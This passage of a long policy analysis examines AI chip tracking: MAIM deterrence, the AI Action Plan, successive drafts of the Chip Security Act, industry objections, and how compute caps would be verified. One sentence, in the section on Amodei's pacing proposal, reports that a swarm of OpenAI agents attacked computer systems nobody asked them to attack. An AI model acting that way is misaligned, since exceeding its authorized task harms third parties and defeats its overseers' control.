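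Accounting for every advanced chip to stop terrorists would require a program quite unlike the current export controls. An H100 in a Chinese cloud company's data center, with a serial number in a registry and a guard at the door, would count as a success because it is where a responsible government expects it to be, but under American export controls the same chip may be evidence of smuggling. The program would also need records of chips in Texas, which export licenses don't cover, and records of the chips Huawei makes, which only Beijing could supply.

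*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't always keep to this narrower aim. Its example of a smuggling route runs from Singapore to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a small pariah state. Charitably, this is just a realistic example of chips turning up in the wrong place, drawn from violations of the existing controls. But the proposed program would also rely on American inspectors and licenses, and BIS would naturally use them to enforce its existing rules.

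The competitiveness pillar of *Superintelligence Strategy* adds to the confusion. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organization, takes it to mean "ensuring that others don't get to superintelligence first." That goes too far, because *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects monopoly and proposes deterring every state, including the United States, from racing to superintelligence. A country can become stronger by making chips at home and adopting AI quickly without being on course to dominate the others.

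Still, Mazarr has noticed a real difficulty. Hendrycks writes that powerful states "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." If he is right, export controls become more dangerous as they become more effective, because China would have more reason to sabotage American data centers if it fell far behind. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for the United States to be strong but not so far ahead that its rivals panic, and it doesn't say how large a lead would be safe. Without some idea of the safe limit, officials can't tell whether intercepting another shipment of chips bound for China makes their strategy more or less stable.

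### What deterrence needs from a chip count

Under MAIM, a rival can threaten a frontier project without tracking chips, because it only has to find a few very large data centers, which it can do with satellites. A chip registry would help determine whether enough chips are missing to supply a project that nobody has found.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that compute, chips and data centers are unreliable guides to how close a country is to superintelligence. American officials could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and attack. They could also miss a new algorithm that didn't require an unusual number of chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though DeepSeek was a well-known company.

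Arnold also worries that if a breakthrough took only days, spies and inspectors might report it too late. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of an "intelligence recursion," meaning fully autonomous AI research, and superintelligence. They accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race itself, which would make states nervous whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* of premature attacks based on bad intelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja give them a similar answer.

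This is a fair defense of deterrence, but it doesn't show that chip counts measure progress. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter the use of a large fleet of AIs to design its successors. That fleet could run on chips a company had declared years earlier, and Arnold's stockpile would look the same whatever China planned to do with it. A count can show the maximum size of a project, but a rival would still need inspectors, spies or some technical check to learn what the project was doing.

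Hendrycks and Khoja name location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centers among the measures that could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. They admit that states won't rush to adopt these measures without a strong reason, and expect the threat of sabotage to provide one. Tracking would then serve a bargain between rivals, and the United States would have to let its own chips be tracked as well as track China's. Beijing would have little reason to trust a report on American chips from an American company's servers, so the two governments would need a method that both could check.

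### From rogue actors to a China bill

The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the Action Fund, turned the paper into advice for Washington within two weeks. In *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, the fund asked the Trump administration for mandatory location verification on advanced chips and a licensing and notification regime for export-controlled chips. It also suggested that the AI Safety Institute, a government body that studied risks from AI models, could work on export enforcement. The fund named rogue actors as an example of those who should not get the chips, and described competitiveness as a way to "maintain our edge in the AI race."

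By September 2025, the emphasis had shifted to China. The fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* is almost entirely about China, with shorter passages on Russia and Iran. It attributes America's lead to having more and better chips, and says America has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15 percent. It estimates that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. The fund was lobbying for a bill and chose the argument most likely to win votes in Congress, but someone who read only this document would not guess that the strategy behind it had been mainly concerned with terrorists.

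The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has also softened its position on disabling chips, at least in connection with the Chip Security Act. When it endorsed the bill in March 2026, it praised location verification for working "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes." Yet its undated *Action Fund Policy Priorities* supports geofencing that makes chips unusable in unauthorized countries, and a registry of cutting-edge chips. The two positions are compatible if the fund sees the bill as a first step. Whether it does might well matter to a foreign buyer choosing between Nvidia and Huawei.

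The bill is now close to passing. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed in early December 2026 to include it in the annual defense package, which Congress still had to vote on.

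## The AI Action Plan and the Chip Security Act: writing the requirement

The Trump White House published the third plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks wrote theirs from outside the government. The plan begins by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as shown in the annotated text in *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Two of its recommendations concern chip tracking, but neither requires companies to do anything. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress two months before the plan, would create a legal duty, which its sponsors have since rewritten several times.

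### Two recommendations on enforcement

The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Chip tracking falls under the third, where the administration asks the Commerce Department, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Security Council to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips to make sure they are not in countries of concern. The quotation comes from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in an online archive of AI laws and policies.

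The AI Action Plan recommends only that agencies "explore" location verification, so an agency could do so for a year, decide against it and still have followed the plan. The recommendation includes no deadline or reporting requirement. Its goal is well chosen, though, because officials would have to learn only whether a chip is in a forbidden country, which is about as much as they can learn from a landmark server.

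The recommendation on intelligence is firmer. Commerce is to establish a new effort with intelligence officials on enforcing chip controls around the world. They would follow developments in AI hardware and work out which countries smugglers may be using. Commerce could then expand end-use monitoring where the risk is high, especially in countries where BIS has no export control officer. Starting with intelligence suits a bureau with so few people abroad, because an officer who covers several countries can't visit every data center. A tip about a new trading company with a rented warehouse would at least give the officer a place to start.

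### Why the same chapter promotes exports

The AI Action Plan's chapter that calls for keeping chips out of China begins by proposing to export the whole American "AI technology stack", including hardware, models, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Groups of companies would propose export packages to Commerce, and other agencies would help arrange deals that meet American security requirements. The plan warns that these countries will buy from America's rivals if the United States fails to meet their demand. Janet Egan of CNAS calls this a marked change from the Biden administration, which had relied on restricting chips and provoked a backlash from allies.

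The plan emphasizes sales because of how it defines the race. Aschenbrenner measured the American lead in months of capability, while the plan treats it more like market share. Its introduction claims that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. By that measure, an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data center adds to American dominance as long as it stays with its approved user, but it helps China if someone smuggles it to Shenzhen. An official who wants to approve the sale therefore needs some assurance about where the chip will be next year, and tracking could provide it.

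Suppose a friendly country wants 100,000 chips and officials expect smugglers to divert 5,000 of them. Without tracking, officials can refuse the sale and disappoint an ally, or approve it and lose the 5,000. If tracking would cut the loss to 1,000, approval looks much better. But if officials then felt safe enough to approve six such countries instead of one, smugglers would get 6,000 chips, and China would end up with more compute than before even though each sale was safer. The extra sales might be worth that, but the plan offers no way to weigh their value against China's added compute.

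Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, sees a tension between calling for dominance in public and asking allies to build on American technology. He notes that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and he expects partnerships that respect their sovereignty to work better. He wasn't writing about chip tracking, but a chip that reports its location to an American company is a fairly good example of what worries these governments. The plan also recommends using tariffs against partners that undercut American controls, along with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends those controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

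### What agencies have done since July 2025

There is little to report on location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbied for the Chip Security Act, cites Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, as confirming that the government is "actively doing so". This is a lobbying group's account of an official's assurance. The recommendation didn't require the agencies to produce anything, so it's hard to say whether they are behind.

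The government has been more active on enforcement. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at Commerce, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2026 that the government was increasing its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The additional overseas officers in the BIS budget request would serve the plan's aim of wider end-use monitoring, if Congress funds them. Commerce's November 2026 rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies goes beyond both recommendations, since it concerns chips that haven't moved. Progress on the new effort with intelligence officials is harder to judge, partly because successful work of this kind would stay secret.

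The most concrete steps on location have come from Congress and from Nvidia.

### One bill, several texts

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025. The bill's official record lists seven cosponsors, four Democrats and three Republicans. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month, according to CSIS. Huizenga revised the bill in the July 2025 draft described earlier and again in August, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a much longer text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

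| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips covered** | Chips and computers in listed export control categories | Similar categories, limited to products marketed for AI data centers | Similar categories, limited to products designed or marketed for data centers |
| **Deadline** | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
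| **Accepted methods** | Any mechanism on the product that verifies location | Inspections, company certifications, timed signals or others the Secretary accepts | Much the same list, but the mechanism must show only that a chip hasn't gone to a destination of concern |
| **Reporting diversion** | Compulsory, on credible information | Compulsory, on credible information | At the Secretary's discretion, when a check fails to clear a chip |
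| **Stronger mechanisms** | Study within one year; Secretary must require what the study supports | Study within two years; Secretary must require what the study supports | Study within two years and yearly for three more; Secretary may require them |

The committee's March 2026 version kept the bill's main parts. Commerce would require location verification and study further safeguards, and chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, according to a congressional summary in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Under the bill as the Congressional Budget Office described it in 2026, inspections and company statements were acceptable alternatives to trackers. The main shift away from requiring trackers alone therefore came in the summer of 2025, while reporting was still mandatory in March 2026 and had become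 optional by June.

### Which chips count

The sponsors defined the chips by the codes in Commerce's export control list, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporters already have to classify their products under these codes, which leaves less room for dispute about which chips are covered. If BIS changes the thresholds, the set of chips that must be tracked changes too.

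The codes also cover some products that nobody would put in an AI data center. The 2025 drafts let the Secretary of Commerce narrow the definition to products "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use", which would exempt a shop selling powerful graphics cards to gamers. But sellers decide how to market their products. Nvidia redesigned chips to stay under earlier thresholds, and changing a brochure is much cheaper. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment covers products "designed or marketed" for data centers, which is harder to avoid. It excludes ordinary central processors and the switches that route traffic between computers.

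The June amendment would also bar anyone from reading its requirements as covering chips inside the United States. This would spare domestic companies the expense and prevent the act from being used to limit American AI. But it would leave a gap in enforcement, because a front company that buys a server in Texas and ships it abroad under a false description would not install a tracking mechanism first. The server would have one only if the manufacturer had put the same software on every chip it sold. Nvidia might well do that, since maintaining one version of its firmware is simpler than maintaining two, but the amendment would not require it to.

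### How long companies get

The original 180-day deadline would have put the requirement into effect quickly. If smugglers still took 140,000 chips a year to China, the Action Fund's estimate for 2024, each six months of delay would let through up to 70,000 more. That is an upper limit because no mechanism would stop every smuggler from its first day.

But 180 days is very short for a federal rule. Commerce would have had to choose the techniques and write the rule, and companies would have had to test software on equipment that customers depend on. They couldn't have developed new hardware in that time, since a chip takes years to design. Every full text of the bill therefore limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the law takes effect. Commerce can't order companies to invent a technique, but it also can't require a better one that appears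 a month later until it has finished another study.

The June amendment sets several deadlines within its one-year limit. Commerce would begin an assessment on the day the law took effect, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days, and issue the final rule within one year. If Commerce took the full 270 days to propose regulations, it would have 95 days to collect comments and finish the rule. Companies would have to prepare using the proposed rule, because the requirement has the same one-year deadline as the final rule. If the president signed a law with this timetable in December 2026, exporters would face the requirement by December 2027.

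### From a device on the chip to a person with a clipboard

The May 2025 bill required chips to be "outfitted with" a mechanism that verifies their location. In July the sponsors changed this to "secured by", which also covers methods that a manufacturer can't fit to a chip, such as a program of inspections to count the chips in a data center.

The broader wording helps customers with a good reason to refuse remote checks, such as a bank whose servers have no internet connection, and owners of older chips that can't run the new software. But it also lets a company choose the method that reveals least. MIT Technology Review judges signals from the chip the hardest method to evade. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center, concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest. If both are right, a company that insists on paper certifications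 instead is paying more for weaker evidence, and BIS should ask why.

The 2025 drafts accept certifications only from companies headquartered in the United States, or their subsidiaries, and only if they keep continuous and secure control of the chips. This suits Microsoft or Amazon, which run their own data centers abroad. The June amendment adds any other organization that the Secretary considers reliable, so a trusted foreign cloud company could certify its own chips. But the condition about continuous control still mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so a foreign company would have to persuade Commerce that the clause was meant to cover it too.

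The June amendment also changes what a mechanism has to prove. Earlier texts required it to verify a chip's location. The amendment would instead require it to show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names. This is close to the question in the AI Action Plan, and a customer could answer it without disclosing a data center's address. But a chip that a Malaysian company quietly resold to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would still pass, because it would have reached the wrong user without leaving the country.

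The June amendment also lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. BIS could accept a yearly inspection in Norway and demand frequent signals from a new company in a country known for smuggling. This would surely use its staff better than treating both alike. But it could strain diplomatic relations considerably, because a list of countries whose chips need closer watching would resemble the second tier of the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule.

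### When silence becomes a report

In the May 2025 bill, anyone with a license to export the chips would have to tell BIS promptly on learning of any of these:

- The chip is somewhere other than the place named in the license application.
- Someone has diverted it to a different user.
- Someone has tampered with it, or tried to.

The duty would apply only if the exporter had "credible information." Exporters therefore wouldn't have to report every rumor, but they would also have a reason not to investigate, since they would seldom learn anything credible without checking.

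When the buyer in the earlier example unplugs the server and ships it to China, the manufacturer knows only that the signal has stopped. Under the May bill, it could argue that a lost signal isn't credible evidence of diversion. The June amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, so the lost signal could be enough to trigger a report.

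This is the better trigger, but it would produce many false alarms. If exporters had a million chips abroad and 1 percent of them were still offline after the repair period, BIS would receive reports on 10,000 chips, nearly all of them offline for innocent reasons. The bureau would need a way to rank the reports, perhaps by looking for many chips that went offline in the same week at the same company. In the June amendment, the sponsors also made the duty optional. The final rule "may include" it, so Commerce might never create it.

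A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, relies more on whistleblowers than on companies or signals. It would create a BIS program to pay them a share of the fines that result from their information. A warehouse clerk who sees someone relabel a crate of servers may know about a diversion weeks before a missed signal or an inspection reveals it, but the Chip Security Act gives the clerk no incentive to report it.

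### The stronger mechanisms that dropped out

All the texts provide for later improvements. In May 2025 the sponsors wanted Commerce to study two especially intrusive ones. Workload verification would check what kind of computing a chip is doing. The other would "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, possibly by slowing them down or switching them off. Commerce would have had a year for the study and two more years to require whatever mechanisms it found appropriate.

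Both had disappeared by the August draft, although the Secretary could still study any other method that seemed suitable. The 2025 drafts also offered manufacturers faster licensing as an incentive to adopt improvements. By June 2026 the Secretary no longer had to require improvements, even those the study found appropriate. The sponsors' changes would make the bill easier for foreign customers and chipmakers to accept, but they removed a way to act when a chip is found in the wrong place, and any method for telling what a chip in the right place is doing.

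Every revision kept the part of the study that would require Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale. This may be the most useful part, and nobody should choose a mechanism without that estimate. If a skilled engineer can defeat a check on one chip for $50,000, the check is a serious obstacle when each chip takes the same work, but almost no obstacle when the engineer can copy the solution to ten thousand chips for free.

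The August text was untidy in places. It set a two-year deadline for the assessment but made the report on its results due after one year. It also still contained a drafter's bracketed question about what record exporters were supposed to help Commerce maintain. The June amendment resolves some of this by listing who must supply information for the record, including designers, manufacturers, distributors and the people responsible for a site's physical security.

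The sponsors also considered competition, since foreign customers might prefer Huawei's chips if they were comparable and had no tracking. Since July 2025, the texts have let the Secretary waive requirements when foreign chips become a serious problem that other controls have failed to address. The 2025 drafts would have had Commerce notify Congress seven days before a waiver. The June amendment requires 30 days' notice and a finding by the Secretary that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. The waiver suits a plan that counts exports as part of the American lead. An administration keen to sell chips could also try to use it to set the requirement aside, although it would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative case.

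### Passage through Congress

The day before the vote, the advocacy group FDD Action urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to support the bill (FDD Action, *Action Alert*, 2026). The committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said the United States needs confidence that the chips it exports won't reach the Chinese military, and described the purpose as "winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Huizenga and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, both presented the bill as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan. That was politically useful in a Republican House, although the plan had asked agencies only to explore what the bill would require.

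A unanimous committee vote doesn't guarantee a vote in the full House or attention from the Senate, so the sponsors also tried to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. The House passed its defense bill without chip export limits comparable to those the Senate was discussing, according to Kasanmascheff. By November 2026 the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill amid* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to become speaker of the House in January 2027, promised to work to keep the three measures in the final bill. By then, a scandal over Nvidia's relations with a customer in Singapore had made the cause more popular.

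Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. Eastland explains that the White House usually asks for final changes at this stage. The previous year, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove another chip measure from the defense package. This time the chip measures survived. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland that negotiators had barely changed the measures.

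As of December 4, 2026, the negotiators had not released the final text, so Congress had not passed it. Eastland expects it to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad, which suggests that counting chips will remain an alternative to tracking them by signal. The final text will determine whether reporting is compulsory and how easily the Secretary can waive the requirement.

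The administration has discussed all three measures with lawmakers but has not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times. Its own AI Action Plan would make it awkward to oppose location verification outright. But a mandate would take away its choice over whether to require verification, and the president has changed his position on chip sales to China more than once.

### The dispute over a mandate

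The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other leading chip companies, opposes the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 it described the requirements as new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that the association later called them "complex, costly, and unproven" and warned that rushing them into law could undermine foreign trust in American chips.

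The claim that the technology might not work at all has become hard to defend. Nvidia itself has called software location verification "technically feasible to develop", a statement the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes against the industry. Representative Bill Foster, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Nvidia has since gone further in public. It plans to require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, software that can track where processors are for US government audits, according to Eastland.

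Critics have a stronger case when they call the technology untested than when they call it unworkable. Fleet Intelligence began in December 2025 as a tool for customers who want to monitor their own chips, and those customers, unlike smugglers, have no reason to deceive it. The trade associations want the technology validated at a global scale before any mandate, and the Action Fund replies that nobody can do that without deploying it globally. Both have a point, but Commerce could start on a smaller scale by requiring signals first in the few countries where most diversion seems to happen and tracking how often they fail. The June amendment would allow this because the requirement could vary by region.

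The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to the proposal on security grounds. It compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s that let the government read protected communications. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

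The comparison is only partly fair. Clipper existed to give the government access to what people said, whereas a chip can prove its identity to a landmark server without revealing any of its owner's data. Still, the software that sends the proof would give attackers one more thing to exploit on some of the most valuable computers in the world. The sponsors seem to accept that some added risk is unavoidable. Their 2025 drafts said that nothing in the act required mechanisms that "undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, but in June 2026 the phrase became "meaningfully undermine". A customer unwilling to accept even a small risk could ask Commerce to allow inspections instead.

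In June 2026, a group of companies sent a letter supporting the bill. GeoComply, one of the signers, called better location verification a straightforward win for American security and industry. Its business is verifying locations, so it could profit from a mandate, just as Nvidia could lose sales. The letter shows that the industry isn't united, but it provides little evidence about whether the checks would catch smugglers.

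Nvidia also disputes the need for tracking. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the authorities and the press had found an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing capacity China already has. But discovered cases are a poor measure of smuggling when nobody can see where most chips are, and better tracking is one of the few ways to find out whether Nvidia is right.

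### Foster's bill for chips that need a license to run

The industry's warning about trust is most persuasive when it concerns what Congress might require next. Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips, confirming that they were where their export licenses allowed, and to prevent chips from starting up without a proper license. The May 2025 bill required only the tracking and called for a study of disabling chips. The sponsors removed the study from the next draft.

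Foster's planned 2027 bill would revive the idea by requiring each advanced chip to verify its license before connecting, according to Infobae. His party will control the House by then, which should at least get him a hearing.

The timing is bad for foreign buyers. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have spent more than a year explaining that it requires no kill switch, but one of its main sponsors intends to propose something very similar to one within months of the act's likely passage. A data center company in Malaysia that orders chips in early 2027 will expect to use them for years, so it has to consider what Congress may later require of those chips as well as what the law requires when they arrive. Congress could reassure such buyers by applying any operating license requirement only to chips sold after the requirement takes effect, but that would give smugglers a reason to stockpile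 older chips.

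## Preserving a lead or capping capability: what the plans want from tracking

Huizenga's June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act leaves out chips inside the United States. This makes sense if Congress wants tracking to preserve America's lead over China, but not if it wants to cap capability. A cap would also have to bind the United States, which has most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

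### What inspectors have to count

To measure a lead in compute, American officials need a figure for their own country and another for China. The American figure can be fairly rough, since an undercount would only make the lead look smaller than it is. The Chinese figure takes more work, because officials have to find out how many American chips have reached China, then add the chips China makes and the foreign chips its companies rent. Export records don't show Huawei's output or who is renting a server in Malaysia.

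Someone also has to compare the two figures. Vivek Chilukuri, in the CNAS commentary on the AI Action Plan, calls the lack of such comparisons a major gap. Intelligence agencies usually study foreign countries while the Commerce Department studies the United States, and they rarely combine their analyses.

A cap requires a count of everyone's chips. An undercount in Texas would matter as much as one in Shenzhen, because China would rely on the American count to decide how far to hold back. Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are being used for. A data center with 50,000 chips might be using them to answer customers' questions or to train a model that breaks the limit.

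Evidence that a government can't share is of little use under a cap, because each government has to convince the other that it is complying. To judge its own lead, by contrast, Washington can use spies, satellite photographs and rough estimates that it never publishes.

### How the three plans compare

| | AI Action Plan | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose chips are tracked** | American chips abroad | No tracking proposed; export controls aim at China | Every advanced chip, with China keeping track of its own |
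| **Who is exempt** | Nobody by name, but the aim concerns foreign countries only | The American-led coalition, which would go on building | No owner; firms with a good record can skip the license if they report every resale and move |
| **What triggers action** | A chip in a country of concern, or intelligence about a smuggling route | A rival superintelligence project, once a nonproliferation deal exists | A missing chip or undeclared data center; separately, a state's bid for dominance |
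| **What follows** | More end-use checks in risky countries | American enforcement, by unspecified means | Fines, criminal charges or a ban on further shipments; sabotage of a state's project |
| **End state** | American dominance, with allies using American technology | A coalition far enough ahead to set the terms of a deal | A stalemate among great powers, then slow development under joint supervision |

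The AI Action Plan fits the goal of preserving a lead. The administration wants to deny compute to foreign adversaries, and it asks agencies to assess how American and adversary AI systems compare. It sets no cap on American AI and treats most regulation of it as an obstacle.

Aschenbrenner wants to preserve a lead, but he would use part of it for safety. If the United States had a two-year lead and paused for six months, it would knowingly let China come six months closer. The Action Plan makes no provision for such a choice. Aschenbrenner also wants limits eventually, but he would have the winning side write them.

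*Superintelligence Strategy* fits poorly with the goal of preserving a lead. Hendrycks and colleagues want to shift attention from "winning the race to superintelligence" to deterrence, and they hope the resulting stalemate will postpone superintelligence. They don't propose a general cap either. They reject a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because no one could verify that the others had stopped.

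Their plan comes closer to a cap in the long run. They don't expect the stalemate to last for decades. They suggest that once AI has made states richer and relations have improved, governments could together supervise a slow automation of AI research, with little tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. They also mention off-switches that several states would control jointly. A participating government would have to let others see its chips and limit its research.

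Hendrycks and colleagues still care somewhat about keeping a lead. They hope to keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront, and they worry that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would give China the West's advantage in chips. But unlike the White House, they would count a steady balance as success.

### Ten units of compute against two

A cap requires more of inspectors than preserving a lead does. Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2. Under a *China limit*, American officials try to hold China at 2 while American companies build as much as they like. Under a *joint limit*, each country agrees to have no more than 5.

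To enforce the China limit, inspectors and intelligence officers must be able to see:

- whether chips sold abroad have reached China
- how many chips China makes, since each new one uses up part of the 2 units
- how much compute Chinese companies rent in other countries

To enforce the joint limit, inspectors must be able to see:

- every advanced chip in both countries, including those in American company and military data centers
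- new chips leaving the factories, wherever those are
- chips that either country owns or rents elsewhere
- what has become of the 5 units the United States gave up
- what the remaining chips are doing, if the agreement also restricts training

The 5 surplus American units would be a serious problem. If American companies stored them in a warehouse, Washington could bring them back within weeks and have 10 units against China's 5 at most. Beijing would therefore want inspectors to seal the chips or watch them being destroyed. It's hard to imagine Congress agreeing to destroy half the country's AI chips while China more than doubled its own.

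The two limits also differ in how much harm a mistake does. If inspectors overlook 1 unit in China under the China limit, China has 3 units and the American advantage falls from fivefold to a little over threefold. At Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress, half an order of magnitude a year, the advantage shrinks from the equivalent of about 17 months of progress to about 13, which is a real loss but still leaves the United States more than a year ahead.

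Under the joint limit, the same mistake puts China ahead, with 6 units against 5, though that lead is worth only about two months of progress. Whether it matters depends on how fast AI is advancing. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, inspectors could allow almost no mistakes, but this one would probably be tolerable if progress is slower.

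The joint limit of 5 units of compute would also fail to keep capability constant. At the same rate of algorithmic progress, developers could use 1.6 units next year to do what takes 5 today, and 0.5 units the year after. A fixed limit on chips would therefore slow AI down without capping it. To cap capability by limiting the number of chips, governments would have to retire about two-thirds of the remaining chips every year.

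A limit on training avoids some of this, because American companies would keep all 10 units of hardware. Governments could forbid anyone to train a model with more than an agreed amount of computing, and lower that amount as algorithms improved. But a location check would then be nearly worthless on its own, because anyone could break the limit without moving a chip. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI software could examine a data center's code and commands on site and report only whether the data center complied, so foreign inspectors wouldn't learn its secrets. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would first have to trust the software.

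### Does denying chips buy time for safety?

Supporters of a lead often argue that it also serves safety, because American developers have time to be careful if China is far behind. In Aschenbrenner's phrase, they can "cash in" part of the lead.

Tracking would help officials judge how much compute they could devote to safety research while keeping their lead. Suppose, in the example, that Washington wants at least 2.5 times as much compute as China for developing new capabilities. If China has 2 units, the United States needs 5 and has 5 left for safety research. If undetected smuggling has raised China's total to 3, the United States needs 7.5 and has 2.5 left. If China has 4, nothing is left. A cautious government that couldn't rule out the higher figures might use no compute for safety research, even if China really had 2 units. A better estimate could therefore be useful even if it never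 led to the recovery of any chips.

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for it because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training. He thinks gaining even a year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

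Amodei proposes three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access much like an employee's, to check that the company kept its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

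Amodei's plan would place evaluators in American developers' offices while using export controls to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and to act against chip smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centers. He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible," as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Only his third step, global coordination, might require both countries to open their chip records to each other.

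Pacing is in effect a cap on capability that rises over time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes it as controlling when developers build AIs above a given level of capability, in one country or internationally. If only the United States adopts pacing, its lead determines how long the cap can stay low. According to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, Amodei accepts this constraint.

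He has defended the combination before, telling ChinaTalk that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed" because his worry was a race between equally matched countries. In Senate testimony for his company, Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips, which is a reason to check its claims about chips against other evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

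The argument's weak point is that a lead only makes caution possible. Export law doesn't require companies to spend the extra time on safety, and no version of the Chip Security Act would either. Kumari reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins." A government with that view would probably use a longer lead to go faster. The case for denial as a safety measure therefore depends on a separate domestic policy, such as Amodei's evaluators, and its advocates should be asked about that policy too.

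Some supporters reply that safety measures would reduce the lead so little that the United States hardly has to choose between the two. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that current proposals for safety laws would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. It guesses that outside safety audits and location verification for chips, which it expects campaigners to ask for next, might add another 1 percent. These are rough guesses about modest rules, and they are little help in estimating the effect of the six-month delay Aschenbrenner has in mind.

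AI Futures Project gives a different reply, arguing that pacing in the United States would also slow China because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. If so, six months of American restraint would shorten the US lead by less than six months. How much less depends on how far Chinese progress relies on copying American models, which chip tracking can't measure.

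### Does denial feed the race?

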